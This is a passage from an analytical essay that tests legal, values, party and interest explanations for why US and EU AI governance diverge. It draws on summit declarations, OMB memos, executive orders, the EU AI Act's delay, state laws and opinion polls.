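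A spokesperson for the science committee said the main concern was definitions. NIST defined an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and generates outputs such as predictions or decisions. The White House definition of an automated system covered "any system, software, or process that uses computation" to determine outcomes or aid decisions. That could include a spreadsheet, although the Blueprint applied only to systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. Lucas and Comer also thought NIST had consulted more openly, through workshops and several public drafts.

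These objections concern drafting more than values. OK Energy Today's *Rep. Lucas charges White House with ignoring congressional AI standards* (2023) reports that Lucas and Comer praised NIST's work for considering risks "without stifling innovation" and wanted the country to adopt AI "that respects democratic values". If Engler's comparison is right, the framework they preferred contained nearly the same principles as the Blueprint. Alondra Nelson said in *Remarks for Dr. Alondra Nelson at the Launch of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) that NIST had been "at the table" when the White House developed the Blueprint.

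By July 2025, when Trump's action plan recommended changes to that NIST framework, the main Republican complaint was about content. The party explanation needs to account for this change within one party.

Trump's first term is an even harder test of this explanation. His administration endorsed the OECD principles in 2019. That February, he had signed an order on American leadership in AI, which led to OMB guidance in November 2020. Brookings describes the guidance as minimalist about regulation but clearly based on risk. OMB told agencies to consider how bad the consequences would be if an AI tool failed, to enforce non-discrimination laws and to consider requiring disclosure. Agencies also had to write plans for regulating AI. By December 2022, only five of 41 major agencies had done so, according to a Stanford report that Engler cites. Neither party had followed through, since Biden had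 been president for most of that time.

In December 2020 Trump issued another order, on trustworthy AI in the federal government. It set nine principles for agencies' own use of AI outside defence and national security. Agencies had to respect the law and the nation's values, including civil rights and privacy, and their systems had to be accurate, safe, understandable and traceable. Agencies also had to monitor the systems, disclose relevant information about their use and be accountable for them. Most of the requirements in the European Guidelines have a counterpart in that list, though environmental well-being does not.

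Supporters of the party explanation can answer that the Republican Party changed between 2020 and 2025, becoming more hostile to diversity programmes and to European rules for American technology companies. This is plausible, but it attributes the split to one movement within the party rather than to the party as a whole. Republicans disagreed about AI even in 2025. The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) reports that when Cruz tried to do so in June, the Republican senator Josh Hawley vowed to remove the provision and Rand Paul said he would support an amendment. John Cornyn, the other Republican senator from Texas, worried about how it would affect the state's new AI law and doubted that Congress could write federal rules that kept up with the technology.

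The party explanation fits the timing of the reversal well, since it began on Trump's first day back in office, but it poorly explains why the US has had no general AI law under presidents of both parties. If it is right, the US will again endorse statements like the one in Paris under a Democratic president, and Democratic states will regulate AI while Republican states mostly will not.

### Interests behind the principles

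Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, sat on the expert group that wrote the European Guidelines and saw how business shaped them. He described the process to Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines*. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining red lines, meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they proposed a list that included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

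Industry representatives then pressed the group to delete the term. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final Guidelines. Twenty-six of the 52 members came from companies or their lobby groups, and four were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, also said that industry participants had played down the risks of AI. The head of Digitaleurope, the lobby group whose role Pachl criticised most, declined to comment.

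Metzinger calls this kind of politics "ethics washing", in which companies take part in a long debate about ethics to delay or prevent laws. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called ethics debates "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". He nevertheless judged the Guidelines the best text of their kind in the world.

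Industry was not responsible for every deletion. Two academics in the group, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw over a section on the long-term risks of very advanced AI, and only a footnote remained. The group also kept part of the idea behind the red lines, since the Guidelines do not allow anyone to trade away human dignity. In *AI at the service of society*, a set of slides from that March, Metzinger (2019) acknowledged that there could still be situations with no ethically acceptable trade-off.

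The AI Act is a more serious problem for Metzinger's account. Five years after industry removed the red lines, EU lawmakers banned social scoring, restricted police use of live facial recognition in public places and required that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot. The Act does not restrict autonomous weapons, because it excludes military uses. If companies joined the ethics debate to prevent legislation, they failed. A defender of the account can say that they at least gained time, since most of the high-risk rules will take effect more than eight years after the Guidelines.

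American companies also have interests that do not depend on who is president. In 2023, under Biden, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Warns Mandating AI Bill of Rights Undermines Global Competitiveness* opposed calls to make the Blueprint mandatory. American companies have more reason to object to the AI Act. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), published by the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that they will bear a disproportionate share of the Act's costs because they supply most of the AI that Europeans use. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. Of 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk, seven are American and one is European.

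Nagrath also objects that the EU calculates maximum fines from a company's worldwide turnover. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while its AI business brought in about $13 billion a year. The maximum fine for a banned practice would be about $19.7 billion, more than the AI business's annual revenue. For most other breaches the maximum would be about $8.5 billion, and actual fines can be far lower.

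These figures explain why American firms dislike the Act, but they do not show that European lawmakers designed it to hurt those firms. If a country imports most of its food, its food safety laws will mostly affect foreign producers, whatever the lawmakers intended. European employers and hospitals will also have to follow the Act when they use high-risk systems.

Mei and Sag suggest that the European side is instead motivated by stability. They argue that the EU uses rights as "rhetorical cover" for rules that manage risk and hold its institutions together. In their account, European states have tried to stop any one of them from dominating the others since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. A state that monopolised AI could upset that balance, so the EU has reason to set common rules and present them as a defence of shared rights. They do not conclude that the American approach is better,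 but they want supporters of the EU's rules to show that the rules work instead of relying on the moral authority of the word "rights".

This explanation is partly convincing, since EU lawmakers did name uniform rules as one of the AI Act's aims. But the balance of power between states does little to explain why they gave rejected job applicants a right to an explanation. A right can both help keep the EU stable and protect the person who uses it. If Europeans prefer stability and Americans prefer a market that adapts quickly, as Mei and Sag conclude, then the two sides do differ in values, though these are different values from the ones Bradford describes.

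A general weakness of the interest explanation is that almost any event serves someone's interest. One could say the EU fined an American company to protect European firms, or chose not to fine it to protect trade with the United States. To test the explanation, we have to say in advance whose interests count. The version about commercial interests predicts that EU regulators will be hardest on foreign companies, and that the EU will soften its rules when European firms have to pay for them or Washington threatens to retaliate.

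### What each explanation predicts

The explanations are easier to tell apart by their predictions than by their accounts of the past. State law is a useful test because states can legislate where Congress has not. They would lose some of that freedom if Congress granted the White House's request to "preempt state AI laws" that the administration considers too burdensome, as reported in PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

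| Explanation | Later US signatures | EU enforcement | US state law | Public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal: same values, different law | Yes to texts that leave companies free, under either party | Regular use of the Act's powers, whatever a company's nationality | Binding laws with principles much like the EU's | Americans and Europeans want similar things |
| Values: same words, different values | No to texts on misinformation or precaution, under either party | Strictest where dignity or disinformation is at stake | Few precautionary laws or limits on speech, in any state | Americans and Europeans differ, whatever their party |
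| Party: who holds the White House | No under Republicans, yes under Democrats | No clear prediction | Laws mainly in Democratic states | Republicans and Democrats differ sharply |
| Interest: profit or power first | Yes if the text helps American companies or costs them nothing | Hardest on foreign firms, softer under pressure from business or Washington | Weaker laws where AI companies lobby hardest | Little effect on policy |

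## Evidence on whether values, law or politics divides them

### What Washington signed in New Delhi

A year after Paris, India hosted the next summit, and this time the United States and Britain endorsed the closing text. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The countries include China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and all 27 EU member states. The US endorsement makes it less likely that the United States rejected the Paris statement because China had signed it. It also contradicts the simplest explanation based on party, that Republican administrations reject such statements, because the same Republican president was in office for both summits.

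The two texts differ a good deal, as a comparison with the Paris statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) shows.

| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Reduce digital divides; a new public-interest AI platform | Make AI resources more affordable; a voluntary charter |
| Rights and equality | AI that is "human rights based"; reflection on gender equality | No mention of human rights or gender |
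| Safety | Praise for the Bletchley Park and Seoul safety summits | "Secure, trustworthy and robust AI"; the word "safety" does not appear |
| Information | Keep addressing risks to "information integrity" | Nothing |
| Markets | Avoid market concentration | Nothing on concentration; wide adoption of AI |
| Work | Study the effects on jobs and working conditions | Training and reskilling |
| Energy | AI "sustainable for people and the planet" | Energy-efficient systems; voluntary principles |
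| Governance | A UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel | No mention of the UN; respect for "national sovereignty" |

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi declaration and once in the Paris statement, but neither text is binding, so this difference in wording explains little.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said "We totally reject global governance of AI" in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He complained that the UN's dialogue on AI governance had an atmosphere of fear, and called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses for centralised control. The Paris statement included the UN dialogue, sustainability and gender equality, which are all missing or much weaker in the New Delhi declaration. Kratsios did not say that these clauses were the reason for the US refusal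 in Paris, but his speech is the closest thing to an official explanation.

He said that policy frameworks, including regulation, are necessary to earn the public's trust, and that governance "must be local". Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) concludes that Washington rejects binding international rules and new international bodies but may be open to voluntary cooperation.

European governments knew before they endorsed the declaration that it would contain little. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft sent to member states' delegations on 10 February, is almost word for word the final text. Endorsing it did not affect the AI Act. Because the declaration contains so little and Iran also endorsed it, endorsement is poor evidence of shared values.

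Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration is harder to explain. Britain had complained that the Paris statement was unclear about global governance and weak on national security. The New Delhi declaration is vaguer about governance and adds little on security beyond noting that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. Britain may have preferred to stay close to Washington both times, though the only evidence for this is that their decisions matched.

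The New Delhi result fits the interest explanation, because the declaration costs American companies nothing. It also fits a narrow version of the values explanation, in which Washington objects to particular subjects such as misinformation and equity. The next summit, in Geneva in 2027, could help show whether Washington objects mainly to these subjects or to who governs AI. If the hosts offered a non-binding text that covered human rights and discrimination but gave the UN no role, an American refusal would point to values, while a signature would suggest that the UN had been the main problem.

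### The safeguards Trump kept

In April 2025, two months after Vance's speech in Paris, the White House budget office (OMB) replaced Biden's rules on how federal agencies use AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) told agencies to cut bureaucracy and adopt AI faster, but it kept a list of minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's civil rights, safety, or access to housing, credit or a job.

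Before an agency uses such a system, it must test it and assess its likely effects, including on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer in the agency who did not help develop the system must check the assessment. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it and keep suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". If a high-impact use does not meet these minimum practices, the agency must stop it.

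An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Small pilot programmes, the intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt from the minimum practices.

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) compares Trump's memo with Biden's and traces both to the Blueprint. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and so has some stake in its influence, but the evidence is good. Biden's memo repeats whole sentences about testing from the Blueprint. Trump's memo kept the definition of AI, most of the minimum practices and the duty to stop using systems that don't meet them. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* also finds that the governance structures survived.

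The cuts fell mostly on individual rights and equality. Agencies no longer have to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision or let them opt out. Vought's memo also drops the words "equity" and "bias". Under Biden's memo, agencies had to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias", while Vought's mentions only unlawful discrimination. Trump also rejects disparate impact as a legal theory, so his administration counts fewer cases as unlawful.

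Suppose the rejected applicant had applied to a federal agency that ranks CVs with software. The agency must still have tested the software, and the applicant may still be able to appeal to a person. But the agency no longer has to tell the applicant that the software counted against them, and an applicant who doesn't know this will find it hard to appeal.

The continuity does not prove that Trump's officials share the values behind the Blueprint. Congress had required OMB guidance on federal use of AI in a 2020 law that also covered civil rights, so the administration could not just drop the subject. Friedler and Selbst add that rewriting everything would have been a lot of work, and that Kratsios and another senior official had worked on AI policy in earlier administrations. The safeguards that Congress had required survived a change of president better than those that rested on Biden's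 orders, which supports the legal explanation in one respect. The cuts to equality provisions fit the party explanation.

### Early access and a voluntary accord

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, the most capable AI models. He told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026). The order disclaims any mandatory licensing or approval of models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

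In *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, Cameron (2026) treated the order as a sharp change of course. The government's concerns did change sharply, but its use of law did not. Sixteen months earlier, Vance had complained in Paris about hand-wringing over safety. Now the government wanted to take the precaution of examining models before their release. An official later told CBS News that the framework was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). But the government kept its rulebook private, which annoyed smaller AI companies (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). It is hard for a small company to prepare for a review without seeing the criteria.

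On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and with Elon Musk of xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It carries no penalties, although the signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

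EU law also requires the makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce those models' risks, but makers that don't can be fined. Washington and Brussels have come closer on what companies should do but still differ on what happens if they don't do it. The legal explanation predicts this. The interest explanation also fits, because an accord without penalties may help companies put off a law, which is what Metzinger meant by ethics washing. The two explanations would predict different responses if a company broke the accord. A government that cared about the substance would then have a reason to ask Congress for a binding version, and companies that had signed in good faith would have less reason to oppose one.

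### Europe's delay

EU lawmakers had already agreed on binding rules, but they had yet to show that they would keep them once companies had to pay for compliance. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready.

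The amending law delays the high-risk rules by 16 months, so an applicant in Lyon must wait until December 2027 for their protection. The rules for AI inside products such as machinery start in August 2028. Lawmakers also extended some relief for small businesses to somewhat larger ones.

They loosened the rules but also added two bans to the Act, and they left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged. The makers of these models have had duties since August 2025, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information from them, evaluate their models and fine them.

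Lawmakers thus postponed the rules that many European employers, banks and manufacturers would have had to follow, and kept to the schedule for rules that fall mostly on American companies. The interest explanation predicts roughly this pattern. Its other prediction, that the EU would give way to Washington, fits the evidence less well, because the EU would then have postponed the rules for general-purpose models first. There is also a reason for the difference that doesn't involve favoring European companies. The Commission had published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, so their makers had guidance that the sellers of hiring software still lacked.

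A delay this long is compatible with holding the principle, but a second one would be much harder to defend once the standards exist. The Commission's choice of cases will also provide evidence, and the charge of protectionism will be much weaker if the Commission treats Mistral as strictly as it treats OpenAI for the same breach.

### State laws

Federal policy is only part of the American position, because California and New York have also passed laws on frontier models (Pillsbury, 2026). California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Most of the companies in Trump's accord therefore already had a legal duty to publish some of their internal controls. But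 Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 after heavy opposition from the industry, which fits the interest explanation that laws will be weaker where AI companies lobby hardest.

California has gone further than the federal government on hiring. Since October 2025, state rules have specified how California's employment discrimination law applies to automated tools, including those with unintended discriminatory effects.

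Colorado came closest to copying the European approach. Its 2024 law would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined much as the Blueprint did. Lawmakers postponed the law, then xAI sued to block it and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In May 2026 Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that drops the duty of care. From January 2027 the new law will require notice when software materially influences an important decision, an explanation if the result is unfavourable, and a chance of human review. Rejected applicants in Colorado should therefore have a right to an explanation under state AI law almost a year before those in the EU have one under the AI Act.

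These states are governed by Democrats, as the party explanation predicts. But Republicans in Texas also passed a binding AI law, in force since January 2026. It bans social scoring by government bodies, much as the EU does. To establish discrimination, it requires proof of intent and treats unequal results alone as insufficient, which matches Trump's position rather than Colorado's. So both parties are willing to pass binding AI rules, but they disagree about what counts as discrimination.

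The attempts to override state laws have not been strictly partisan either. A bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 would have created a federal framework and temporarily suspended certain state AI laws, according to Pillsbury. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that the administration wanted a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property and to prevent censorship. The outcome depends on Congress and the courts. The legal explanation would be stronger if Congress replaced the state laws with comparable federal duties, and the interest explanation would be stronger if it removed them and put little in their place.

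### Public opinion

Americans are no more relaxed about AI than Europeans are, though one might expect them to be if the two held different values about it. In 2025 the Pew Research Center put the same question to people in 25 countries, with about 5,000 respondents in the United States and more than 28,000 elsewhere. Half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, as did half of Italians, and no country had a higher share. Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries similarly found that people in Europe and North America were more nervous about AI, while people in Asia and Latin America were more excited.

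American partisans also differ less about AI than their leaders do, and a president who removes safety rules to speed up AI is not following his own voters' stated wishes. In Pew's data, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. In a poll published in October 2026 by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while only 8% said it was developing too slowly.

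The parties do differ on whom they trust to regulate AI. Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to do it effectively. This gap may reflect views of Trump, who was president at the time, more than views of regulation. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively and 37% trusted the United States.

These surveys count against the idea that European caution and American enthusiasm explain the split, but they are much weaker evidence about values. Two people can both be nervous about AI, one because an employer might use it to discriminate and the other because a government might use it to censor. Someone may also want protection from AI but oppose a new regulator because they expect it to be incompetent. People who say AI is developing too fast have not been asked what they would give up to slow it down.

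Questions that force a choice are more informative. In 2023 Pew asked Americans whether the government should restrict false information online even if this limits freedom of information. Seventy per cent of Democrats said yes, against 39% of Republicans. Many Americans therefore favour something close to the European view, whatever the First Amendment allows, on the subject where the values explanation seemed strongest. The evidence lacks a survey that puts such choices to Americans and Europeans in the same words, such as whether an employer should give up a slightly more accurate hiring tool because it rejects more women. If both publics answered alike, their governments' disagreement would have to come from law, party or interest.
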